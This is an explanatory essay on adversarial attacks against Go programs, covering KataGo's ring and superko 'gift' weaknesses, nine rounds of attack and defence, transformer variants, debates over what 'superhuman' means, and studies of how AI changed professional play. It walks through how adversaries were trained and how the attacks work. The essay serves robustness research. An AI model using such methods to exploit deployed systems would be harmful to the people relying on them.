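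Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. The benchmark is the extra search the program needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program needs more than that to beat an adversary that loses to amateurs, it is bad at correcting its own mistakes.

### Training on ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. Go players online found other kinds of ring, and the share of games that started from special positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. The new networks learned to beat the original adversary. But according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, the researchers were then able to train the adversary further until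 it beat the new networks as well.

Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later networks. They told Wu about their new attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from those attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then attacked again. The table shows how often ring adversaries won.

| KataGo network | Network the adversary trained against | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
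|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | May 2023 | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | December 2023 | 3% | – |
| May 2024 | May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

The new positions worked against the attack they came from (third row) but not against the next one (fourth row). In Tseng and colleagues' headline result, fine-tuning raised the adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. The attacks succeeded less often at the deeper search settings in the table.

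The last round of fine-tuning took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics card, less than 1% of the 41,511 days used to train the May 2024 network. However, it built on 3,378 days of earlier training of the adversary.

The training did make attacks harder. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network almost always built the same shape inside the ring, which suggests that fewer variations still worked. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten earlier programs by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack against the network at 512 visits. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network made a larger, oblong ring, which was easier to copy. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third try. The differences between these rings hardly matter to a human defender, because the right response is always to capture the small group inside before losing the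 ring.

### The gift attack

One adversary found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network becomes superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose the adversary is Black and has a dead group with only one eye. A single white stone sits where the group needs a second eye.

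1. White plays another stone next to the first one, for no good reason. The two stones now have only one liberty.
2. Black plays on that liberty and captures both stones.
3. White wants to capture the stone that Black has just played, by putting a stone back where the first white stone was. The board would then look exactly as it did before step 1, so the rule forbids this.
4. White has to play somewhere else. Black uses the next turn to complete the second eye, and the dead group comes back to life.

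*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo offered two stones at move 344, and the adversary's group was alive by move 347. It still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu called this a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where it is nearly always harmless because the moves come in a different order. Some versions of the superko rule also take into account whose turn it is, and would allow the recapture in step 3. When Wu switched between versions, the network's predictions in these positions didn't change. Its predictions about the shape seem to come from all the games in which the rule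 made no difference.

More search fixes this weakness much faster than it fixes rings, because KataGo needs to look only a few moves ahead. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above about 1,024 visits. Pelrine could carry out the attack when KataGo used a single visit, but he failed several times at 256 and 512 visits because KataGo no longer offered the stones, even when he set up the right shapes.

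### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training against one attack at a time leaves the defender vulnerable to the next, so Tseng and colleagues repeated the process themselves to try to exhaust the possible attacks. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. Then they trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

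KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating earlier adversaries. It rarely reached 100%, although these adversaries play badly and always rely on the same plan.

After nine rounds, the final KataGo network still often lost to the ninth adversary, which it hadn't trained against. The adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the adversary, including all earlier rounds, took 26% as much computation as training the defended network. The adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's official December 2023 network, which it had never played and which had learned from a different collection of rings.

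The researchers then trained a separate adversary that had no access to the networks from the earlier rounds. They started it from a version of the original adversary that didn't yet use rings. They trained it with 5% of the defended network's compute, and it won 81% of its games at 512 visits.

This adversary leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture, while KataGo builds a long ring held together by "bamboo joints". A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them, and it is normally safe because a player who loses one of the two connecting points can take the other. Finally, the adversary threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo connects it, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have avoided this by capturing one of the exposed stones instead.

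With more search, KataGo defended much better against this adversary, cutting its win rate to 4% at 4,096 visits. Another new adversary, which started from the finished ring adversary, won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than KataGo's 512, but that wasn't why they won, since the second did just as well with only 64.

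Four-fifths of the games in this training were ordinary self-play, so KataGo lost little of its normal strength. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the final network is 107 Elo points weaker than the original at 4,096 visits and still clearly superhuman.

Most of the compute went into finding attacks. The nine rounds of defence took the equivalent of 282 days on one V100 GPU, and the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The low percentages for the attackers are therefore slightly misleading, because they compare the compute for an attack with the compute used to train the whole KataGo network, most of which went into learning ordinary Go. Defending against a known attack takes little compute, but the defender has to find every attack that works, while the attacker needs only one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way to find attacks might make this kind of training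 succeed.

### Changing the network

*Vision transformer*, a third page on the project's website, points out that every program known to be vulnerable to rings used a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network updates a point on the board mainly from nearby points, so information about a large group has to pass through many layers. In a transformer, the design used for language models, a single layer can update any part of the board using information from any other part. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer might not have it.

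Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch through self-play. They estimate that it matches the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, it misplayed the flying dagger opening. KataGo's developers had used special positions to train their program on this opening, but Tseng and colleagues left those positions out.

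The original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at 65,536 visits, and the transformer was the easiest of the repaired programs to beat this way.

Fine-tuning the adversary for this attack took 409 V100 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer's entire training. Including the original adversary's training, the attack took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer. The attack shows that a strong transformer can have this weakness, but not that attacking transformers takes little compute.

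The researchers checked whether the transformer was simply too shallow to process a large ring. On an 11-by-11 board, where rings are smaller, they set up a position that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. The transformer could evidently process a position of this size, and the ring caused its error. With 2,048 visits, it evaluated the original position correctly.

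They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The adversary tuned to beat the transformer beat this network too, so its attack didn't depend on a quirk of transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, but the convolutional one did so at a lower level of play. Transformers may therefore be slightly more robust at a given strength.

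In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined the two designs in a network called ResTNet. Its convolutional layers pick up local patterns, and transformer layers between them connect distant parts of the board. They compared a ten-block ResTNet with a ten-block, purely convolutional network, and trained both on a million games between strong human amateurs.

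The convolutional network and ResTNet each played 720 games against the original adversary, 30 from each of 24 openings. The openings came from games between KataGo and that adversary, and each already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of the games against the convolutional network and 24% of those against ResTNet. ResTNet was also better at predicting which rings would survive, and slightly stronger in ordinary games.

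Both networks had learned from the same games, so the improvement almost certainly comes from the design. But Ju and colleagues don't report fine-tuning the adversary against ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original adversary but did much worse once the adversary had adapted. ResTNet's 24% is therefore not good evidence that the network would withstand a new attack.

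KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its public update log, the first official release that supports them came out on 29 July 2026, and the first transformer networks joined the main training run on 25 August. On 15 September, the developers wrote that training was going well but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in training. The log has nothing about rings, and no published study appears to have tested an adversary against the new networks. Nobody knows whether the strongest version of KataGo still has the weakness, but the earlier results give little reason to assume that it has gone.

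### Why the weakness keeps coming back

Wu's original explanation was that the networks count a ring's liberties more than once. In a post that luigi quotes in the forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go*, he added that counting this way gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of ordinary positions. Even a group that forms a large ring often has enough real liberties to survive. The network therefore gains little from learning a more complicated rule that accounts for rings.

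Convolution can't be the whole explanation for the weakness, because a transformer trained in the same way was also vulnerable. Network design may still affect how easily a program learns about rings, as ResTNet's results suggest. Nobody has tested a much deeper transformer.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same habits and blind spots, so neither side has a reason to build a ring. If this is right, adding ring positions to the training should help, and it did, up to a point. A network trained on human games might also avoid the problem, but Ju and colleagues' convolutional network had learned only from such games, and the adversary still beat it 70% of the time. That network was far weaker than KataGo, which may explain some of the losses, but self-play probably isn't necessary to produce the fault. Wu notes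 that rings are rare in professional games too, so the more important problem seems to be that networks train on few rings in either case.

Rarity alone doesn't explain why KataGo kept losing after it had trained on thousands of games with rings. Wu later pointed out, in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, that rings differ in size, in whether they have an eye, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether the stones inside could live. Together these differences produce an enormous number of different fights. Other fights are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. What a network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to rings, or even from one kind of ring to another.

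This explanation predicts that each defence will stop the attack it was trained on but fail against a slightly different ring, as happened in both KataGo's official training and the nine rounds. The gift attack fits the same pattern, because the superko rule affects the result so rarely that the network seems to have learned to ignore it. But the explanation doesn't show why the network doesn't learn a general rule.

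More varied training could show how much of the weakness comes from rings being rare in training games. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a population of strategies, or using the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash. luigi suggested training KataGo on a board whose opposite edges are joined, where rings are more common. If a network trained in such a way still lost to new kinds of ring, the problem would lie more in how networks generalise than in which games they train on.

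### Are Go programs unusually fragile?

Other AI systems have serious hidden weaknesses too. Specially trained opponents have beaten simulated robots, and top entries in a computer poker competition lost more to a simple program built to exploit them than they would have by folding every hand. Tseng and colleagues add that image classifiers and language models also fail badly when people design inputs to mislead them. They conclude that if AI is this hard to defend in a self-contained game, it will probably be harder to defend in more open-ended uses.

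That conclusion is plausible, but a Go program is harder to defend than it first appears. The attacker has few options on any one turn, but makes more than a hundred moves in a game and can steer towards positions that never came up in KataGo's training. A single mistake can also be unusually damaging, since a player who loses one large ring of stones can lose over 100 points.

At 512 visits, none of the new ring or gift attacks worked on boards smaller than 11 by 11, and some needed 15 by 15. A program that plays almost perfectly has few mistakes to exploit, however it was trained, and Wu considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, in the sense that KataGo finds most of the best opening lines.

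These tests also favour the attacker because the adversary could play as many training games as it needed against a network that never changed. A person who had lost a few games to the same trick would start to look out for it. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the program keep learning while the adversary trains, but they didn't test this.

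## What it takes to call a program superhuman

Every KataGo network that researchers have tried hard to exploit has lost to opponents that amateurs can beat. The same networks would beat any professional in an ordinary game. Whether to call such a program superhuman depends on what the word means, and people use it in at least four ways:

- The program beats the best humans in ordinary play.
- No human can beat it, whatever they try.
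- It doesn't play any kind of position worse than a competent human would.
- It plays almost perfectly.

A program can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. A checkers program that follows the published solution can't lose from the starting position, but it might play badly in positions that never arise in those games. A program that always played at least as well as a competent amateur could still lose to the world champion.

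### The evidence for each definition

In ordinary play, people prepare for the program roughly as they would for each other. Games against the top players can show that a program beats them, and handicap games help when it wins every even game. Chess engines are clearly superhuman, and so is KataGo with enough search, as the handicap matches confirm. In poker, Wang and colleagues cite Libratus, which beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em.

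Showing that no human can beat a program is much harder, because a single successful method would disprove it, however many games the program had won. Testers can pay strong players to look for weaknesses, or train adversaries and see whether people can copy them. But a failed search is weak evidence. In the online discussion of the summary by Gleave and colleagues, one of the researchers recalled that the team doubted their method could beat KataGo again after they blocked the pass trick. They considered cancelling the training run and let it continue only because they had idle graphics cards. A few days later, the adversary began to win. If they had stopped, others might have taken the failed attack as a sign that KataGo was safe.

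Poker researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by calculating exploitability. The limit hold'em program Cepheus meets the definition for all practical purposes by that measure. Nobody knows whether chess engines do. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest testing the attack on strong programs in other games. In chess, "beat" should also mean scoring more than half the points. Otherwise, a person who had memorised one drawn game against an engine that always repeats its moves could keep it from winning.

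Testers can use the human-robustness test of Tseng and colleagues to find out whether a program ever plays worse than a competent human. In this test, a person of ordinary skill (a standard from patent law) takes over some of the program's decisions. Testers can make the test stricter by using a professional or a world champion, or by requiring that the person's help never improves the final score by more than about five points. Every Go program that Tseng and colleagues tested failed the weakest version, so they didn't need the stricter ones.

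The test also has to specify which opponents the program might face. Otherwise, they could include one that resigns when it detects a human making the moves but never loses to a program, and no program could pass.

Chess engines may also fail this test, at least with as little search as Leela used when it blundered into a forced checkmate. They should make such mistakes much less often at full strength, but nobody can check every kind of position.

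A claim of perfect play requires an exact solution to the game or something close to one. Cepheus meets this standard, but its low exploitability doesn't rule out bad decisions in situations that its own strategy almost never reaches. Top chess engines draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, as near-perfect players would if chess is a draw. But two engines with the same blind spots might also draw, so these results don't prove that the engines are near-perfect. KataGo doesn't meet the standard, because it misplays ring-shaped groups of stones and many endgame problems that a solver can answer exactly.

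The table shows where the programs stand.

| Program | Beats the best humans in ordinary play | No human can beat it | Never worse than a competent human | Almost perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Yes | Yes, apart from luck and a tiny margin | Unknown | Yes |
| Libratus | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stockfish and Leela | Yes | Probably | Unknown at full strength | Possibly |
| KataGo, 2022–2023 networks | Yes | No | No | No |

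### The argument that no Go program is superhuman

In early 2023, a forum post titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that people were wrong to think the contest between humans and programs in Go was over. Its author had at first assumed, wrongly, that the ring-building adversary was a strong player and that no human could do what it did. The author had also been certain that programs like AlphaGo reliably understood liberties and living groups, because Go has so few basic concepts.

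The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program is superhuman at Go only if people can't reliably beat it.
2. People can reliably beat KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, at settings far above human strength.
3. The other top programs have the same weakness.
4. So there are probably no superhuman Go programs.

By 2023 there was strong evidence that people could reliably beat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine had won nearly all his games against a top version. A reader new to Go asked whether Pelrine had faced a weakened program, since he beat KataGo at 100,000 visits and an adversarial program had beaten it at ten million. Another reader replied that KataGo at 100,000 visits is still far stronger than any human in normal play.

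The evidence about later versions is weaker. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network too, but nobody has reported beating KataGo's new transformer networks this way.

People have also beaten several other programs with rings, but for Golaxy, a strong Chinese program, the researchers had only a video of ring positions that it misjudged. They pointed out in the discussion that this doesn't show an opponent could create such a position in a real game, so the post's "probably" is appropriate.

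Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, which defines a superhuman program as one that no human can beat. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, and David Wu, KataGo's creator, accept the facts but describe them differently. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Gleave says his team has started calling such programs "typically superhuman". Wu calls them "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Wu's description is more informative, though "worst cases" could mean either opponents who know the weakness or positions the program misunderstands.

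### Is the winner really playing better Go?

Treating the adversary's and Pelrine's wins against KataGo as evidence that it isn't superhuman seems odd, because the adversary loses to novices and Pelrine would lose an ordinary game to professionals whom KataGo beats easily. The post's author replies that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the match score doesn't depend on where the knowledge came from.

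The weakness also concerns a basic part of the game. In another forum discussion, *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, an amateur of about 3 dan explained how people judge a race between two groups. A player with 21 liberties against 20 knows they will win without searching through the roughly 40 moves it would take to play out the race, because a simple rule gives the answer. KataGo's network seems to have learned a version of this rule that fails for rings. In that part of the board, the human plays better Go than KataGo, even if they are much weaker everywhere else.

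This reply answers the objection that the wins were a trick unrelated to Go, but it doesn't make Pelrine a better player overall or change who would win an ordinary game.

### Does it matter that a machine found the method?

One commenter on the post objected that people were only using a strategy that a computer had found using a lot of resources. The author considered this normal preparation, because someone who beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with a line from a computer, a friend or an opening book would still have beaten him.

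The commenter then imagined a player who could consult a simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program to beat it, and thought it was borderline whether that player would deserve credit for the win. The author replied that nobody could memorise every winning line, so the program would have to give the player a general idea to apply in new positions. Learning and applying such ideas is most of what chess players do. The author agreed there was a limit. If a computer discovered that two silly opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke, playing them wouldn't count as beating him at chess.

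Pelrine's wins are on the right side of that limit, since he had to apply the idea in positions he hadn't seen before.

The objection does show that the claim that no human can beat a program is ambiguous. For about three years, until the adversary revealed the weakness with rings, KataGo may have been unbeatable for people who prepared in other ways. People then learned the method and beat it, even though the network hadn't changed. Anyone who uses this definition should say what kinds of preparation they allow.

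### Would more search or a patch settle it?

One of the researchers noted that search is guaranteed to fix any mistake only in the limit of infinite search. Even a search too slow for normal play didn't fix all of KataGo's mistakes.

A commenter on the summary by Gleave and colleagues considered the attack a curiosity and expected new training to solve the problem. Another replied that people might never find another weakness in Go programs simply because few have a reason to look, and doubted that the first commenter would bet at 1,000 to 1 that 50 researcher-years of searching would find nothing new. Tseng and colleagues later supported the second commenter's view by finding new rings and the gift attack in networks trained against the original method.

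However, training and search help, especially together. According to Wang and colleagues, a retrained adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network when the network searched with 4,096 visits, but only 17.5% of 40 games when it searched with 100,000.

If the attacks that still worked against a patched program were too complicated for a human to carry out, no human could beat it, even though a trained adversary still could. KataGo's December 2023 network hadn't reached that point, because Pelrine beat it at 4,096 visits.

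### The frozen grandmaster

The strongest argument that the comparison is unfair to KataGo is that its network stays fixed while the attacker trains. A human champion who lost to a strange trick would remember it, and other players would hear about it. This objection makes little difference to someone who downloads a program and relies on it, since that program won't learn from its losses. But it does matter to the conclusion that KataGo has a kind of weakness that humans don't.

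Commenters in the "Human beats SOTA Go AI" discussion suggested a way to make the comparison fairer. Suppose someone could copy a grandmaster, reset the copy's memory after every game, and train an opponent only to beat that copy. To match the attack on KataGo, the opponent would also need to:

- ask the copy what it would play in any position
- practise first against weaker versions, such as the same grandmaster as a child
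- play about a million games

Even at ten minutes per game, a million games would take about 19 years without a break.

The opponent would probably find some way to win. If the copy always started in the same state and responded in the same way, the opponent could find one winning game by trial and error and then repeat it. Those wins would be weak evidence about the grandmaster's understanding, so one commenter assumed that the copy would vary its moves. A better test would also check whether the method worked against other grandmasters and whether an ordinary player could learn it, since other Go programs share KataGo's weakness with rings and ordinary players can learn to exploit it.

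A program could probably learn to do more against a particular opponent than replay a memorised win. Chess players already prepare lines that aren't theoretically best but lead a particular opponent into trouble, and new styles of play have caught strong players unprepared. Leela's odds networks win partly by setting traps that humans fall into. One commenter speculated that studying millions of games against the same professional might reveal a blind spot the professional had never noticed.

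But none of this shows that a beginner could learn to beat a champion. Leela is a very strong player even without its traps, and the people who prepare difficult lines against champions are usually strong players too. Professionals have had centuries to look for easy tricks against one another, with money and titles at stake, but no known trick lets weak players beat them reliably. The "no superhuman Go AIs" post predicts that a computer could find flaws in Carlsen's play but that only another top grandmaster could exploit them.

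This history isn't conclusive, because nobody has been able to search for human weaknesses as thoroughly as Wang and colleagues searched for KataGo's. Researchers could run the attack on a program trained to imitate a particular grandmaster, but the program might have faults that the grandmaster doesn't. So we know that people who can learn from their losses don't have an obvious weakness of this size, but we don't know whether a copy of a person that couldn't learn would have one.

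One difference doesn't depend on the thought experiment. Someone can tell a novice how to avoid every attack that Tseng and colleagues describe. Against the gift attack, for instance, the novice shouldn't offer the two stones. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can make the right decisions virtually every time, whereas KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring.

People don't always stop making a mistake once they are told about it. Optical illusions still work on people who know about them, and one commenter noted that some people fall for the same manipulation repeatedly. In a board game, though, a player whose intuition is wrong can stop and count. If the frozen grandmaster had a weakness as simple as KataGo's, the real grandmaster could probably avoid it soon after hearing about it. The copy can't learn this way because it is reset, so even a fair test of it could be misleading about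 the person.

### Two stones taken and nine given

The definitions conflict most clearly on two results. Shin Jin-seo, the world's best player, had two extra stones and far more thinking time when he won his July 2026 series against KataGo 2–1. Pelrine, a strong amateur, gave a version of KataGo nine extra stones and won by capturing a ring of its stones.

Handicaps can't measure a single kind of strength, because these results would then make Pelrine at least eleven stones stronger than Shin. That is absurd, since Pelrine is an amateur whose rank the forum post estimates to be roughly equivalent to an international master's title in chess. The two programs did differ, as Pelrine played JBXKata005 soon after the discovery of the ring attack, while Shin presumably faced a later network that had trained on rings for several years. But this difference can't explain an eleven-stone gap, because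 the earlier version was already far stronger than people in ordinary games.

Shin's match supports the claim that KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play. His wins show that people can still compete with the best AI, as the Korean news agency Yonhap said (relayed by 观察者网), but only with a head start. Pelrine's game doesn't count against the claim as long as "ordinary" excludes preparation aimed at a program's known faults. People need to decide on that exclusion in advance, or they could dismiss any loss as unusual. The exclusion may also become harder to justify, because if every professional learned to build rings against programs, doing so would be as ordinary as playing a well-known opening.

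The two-stone match doesn't show how close KataGo is to perfect play, since even a perfect player might lose to Shin after giving him two stones. Pelrine's game is much more informative, because JBXKata005 lost despite receiving nine stones, which a perfect player could never do.

It also played worse than a competent human would have. A player of ordinary skill who took over while the program's group was still easy to save would very probably have won. Shin's match can't change this result, because one such weakness is enough to fail the test.

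The nine-stone game also shows that a human could beat JBXKata005. A win in an even game would have been enough, but the handicap makes it very unlikely that Pelrine was just lucky. Nobody has published an attempt to do the same to the version that Shin played, so we don't know whether anyone could.

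## What human experts can judge and learn

People who can't beat a program can still sometimes prove that it has made a mistake. It is harder to establish whether they can learn to play better from it, because a player may copy a program's moves without understanding them.

### Judging a stronger player

An expert's surprise at a stronger program's move is poor evidence that the move is bad. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators but turned out to be exceptionally strong. Experts judge most positions by comparing them with others they have seen. When such a judgment conflicts with a much stronger program's evaluation, the program is usually right.

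Some claims don't depend on that kind of judgment. Anyone who can count liberties can work out who will win a simple race between two groups, and playing out the moves proves it. So people who would lose an ordinary game to KataGo could still point out its mistakes with rings of stones and suggest a cause.

The experts learned how to exploit rings only from the adversary's games, and they were much better at explaining KataGo's failures than at predicting them. Testers should therefore use an automated search to find games that a strong program loses, then ask experts what the program should have done. If experts look at a program's ordinary games and see nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that the program has no serious faults.

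The ring attack also shows that a program's wins don't prove it has learned even a basic rule in a form that always works. A beginner who knows that the side with more liberties wins a simple race can apply this rule to a ring as easily as to any other group. KataGo misjudges rings, but it will still beat the beginner in an ordinary game, because most moves in Go depend on judgments that no short rule covers, and KataGo makes those judgments better than any human.

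### Professional Go since AlphaGo

Lee said AlphaGo's play made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tested whether professionals' moves improved afterwards. They analysed 5.86 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They included only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier research suggested players had learned from AI mainly in those moves.

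They used KataGo to judge each move and calculated a decision quality index:

$$\text{DQI}=100-(W_{\text{KataGo}}-W_{\text{human}})$$

Here $W_{\text{KataGo}}$ is the estimated percentage chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move, and $W_{\text{human}}$ is the chance after the professional's move. If these are 52% and 49%, the professional's move scores 97. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice and so scored 100.

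The index changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply just as superhuman programs appeared. This pattern is strong evidence that AI caused the rise.

Shin and colleagues also looked for new ideas by finding the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their data. These new moves came later and later as the number of recorded games grew, but after 2016 they started to come earlier. The table shows the average quality of moves compared with ordinary moves before AI, adjusted for the player and the move number.

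| Type of move | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than ordinary ones and are now nearly as good. But these figures don't establish the title's claim that novelty improved human play. Each game has only one first new move among the 60, so these moves directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement. A new move could also help indirectly, by leading to positions that the players handle better. But if professionals simply copied openings from programs, their games would also depart from the old records earlier. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

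### Understanding or memorised openings?

The simplest rival explanation is that professionals memorised the openings KataGo plays most often. Shin and colleagues ran several tests and concluded that memorisation couldn't explain all of the improvement. In September 2025, a competitive Go player disagreed in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, arguing that the tests are based on a misunderstanding of how people memorise Go. The table shows three of the tests and the player's objections.

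| Test | Result | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out moves that match KataGo's first choice | Quality still rose | There are often more than ten almost equally good moves, and players know many of KataGo's other choices |
| Look only at later moves, when 99% of games no longer match any earlier one | Quality still rose up to move 50 | The whole board is new, but players are still following memorised sequences in each area |
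| Look only at replies to moves that KataGo wouldn't have chosen | Quality still rose | Those moves are often well known too, and so are the replies |

Chess players can memorise whole positions because the board is small and every piece matters. Go players memorise sequences for one corner or side at a time, and these hardly affect one another early on. A player who knew 20 sequences for each of the four corners could combine them in 160,000 ways, even without changing the order of the moves. In the critic's example, a practice game differed from all 80,000 games in a database by move 7, but at move 36 both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

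The objections are convincing, so the tests can't rule out memorised local sequences. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves by AI programs to the older games and found that the professionals' new moves still came earlier. This test has the same problem, because a player can combine copied sequences in a way that no program played.

The critic goes further and argues that AI has had little effect on how well people play. An earlier study by Shin and others found improvement only in the first 60 moves of a game, which typically lasts about 240. The critic estimates making only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a tournament game, and says later decisions usually matter more.

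The improvement up to move 60 does seem small in terms of points on the board. A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18 percentage points over the 30 moves each player makes. On the critic's computer, lowering White's bonus from 7.5 to 6.5 points reduces White's chance of winning from an empty board from 60% to 44%. One point is worth about 16 percentage points early in the game, so the improvement is worth only a little over one point. For comparison, the two stones Shin Jin-seo received against KataGo were worth about 18 points.

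But the lack of improvement after move 60 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index depends on how close the game is. The critic points out that a one-point mistake can greatly reduce a player's chance of winning a level game but barely affects a decided one. If professionals now make fewer mistakes in the opening, more of their games should still be close at move 60. Later mistakes of the same size would then lower their winning chances more than before. Professionals could therefore have improved after move 60 without any improvement in the index. A better test would count the points lost at each stage in games that were equally close.

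The data support the conclusion that professionals play better openings because of AI, and that at least part of the improvement is probably memorised. Players can still win games with memorised knowledge. Shin Jin-seo relied on a long, well-known opening sequence when he beat KataGo in the second game of their match. The critic also knows individual players who have clearly improved by studying with AI, although the averages don't show how common this is.

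### More unsettled positions

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines the kind of positions professionals play, up to move 200. It measures "tension", which is high when many unsettled parts of the board affect one another.

They divide the board into groups of stones and contested areas, which are empty areas where KataGo is unsure who will end up with the territory. To find out how strongly two of these parts are connected, they add a stone at a random empty point and see how KataGo's prediction changes for each part. They repeat this with several stones and calculate the strength of the connection as

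$$w_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\left|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\right|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between parts *i* and *j*, and $L_0$ is a length that shrinks as the board fills. $\Delta_i$ is the change in the predicted ownership of part *i*, and the bar means an average over the added stones. $E_i$ depends on a group's liberties or the size of a contested area.

The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these connections, and it rises when many parts are strongly connected at once. It is 1 for two parts joined by a connection of strength 1, and 2 for three parts that are all connected to one another with strength 1.

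Cerioli and colleagues applied this to professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was higher after 2016 than between 2000 and 2015, and closer to the level in games by Leela Zero. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before AlphaGo.

However, tension had already started rising around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues link this to early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, but those programs were still much weaker than professionals, so it is hard to see what professionals could have learned from them. Changes in the mix of games and in who was playing could also explain part of the rise, since the data include Japanese title matches and international tournaments, some of which didn't exist in 1980.

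Among amateurs, tension falls as players improve, so higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play. Beginners' games have even more tension than games of random moves, because beginners keep fighting at close quarters and leave many weak groups. Professionals' games also have fewer captures and longer distances between moves than beginners' games. The researchers therefore interpret the rise in tension since 2016 as a shift towards the engines' style, which is plausible.

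The title says that AI taught people to handle this complexity, but the study doesn't test that directly. Cerioli and colleagues counted mistakes, which they defined as moves that lost more than three points according to KataGo. In games since 2016 that were still close, professionals made such mistakes on 4.4% of moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of tournament programs. Professionals made almost none in the first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to 5–10% in the middle of the game and nearly 15% around moves 170 to 190.

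These figures support the critic's view that most games aren't decided in the opening. But without the same count for games before 2016, we can't tell whether professionals now handle difficult positions better or just play more of them. The count also depends on which positions are included. Over whole games, the programs seemed to make four times as many mistakes as the professionals, largely because programs give up points when safely ahead and keep playing when hopelessly behind.

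### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Experiments can test learning more directly than old game records can. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that were new to people and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

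When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces thousands of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a set of weights on these numbers, which gives every position a score. To find a concept, they compare a line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with one that it rejects. They look for weights *v*, with as few as possible different from zero, that satisfy

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \geq\ v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

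at every step *t*. Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the internal numbers for the positions in the preferred and rejected lines. The preferred line therefore always scores at least as high on the concept as the rejected one. For concepts that describe something to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

Most of the concepts were useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers applied two filters. They tried to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero, and kept it only if training on some example positions helped with others. They also required the concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. The filters removed about 98% of the concepts.

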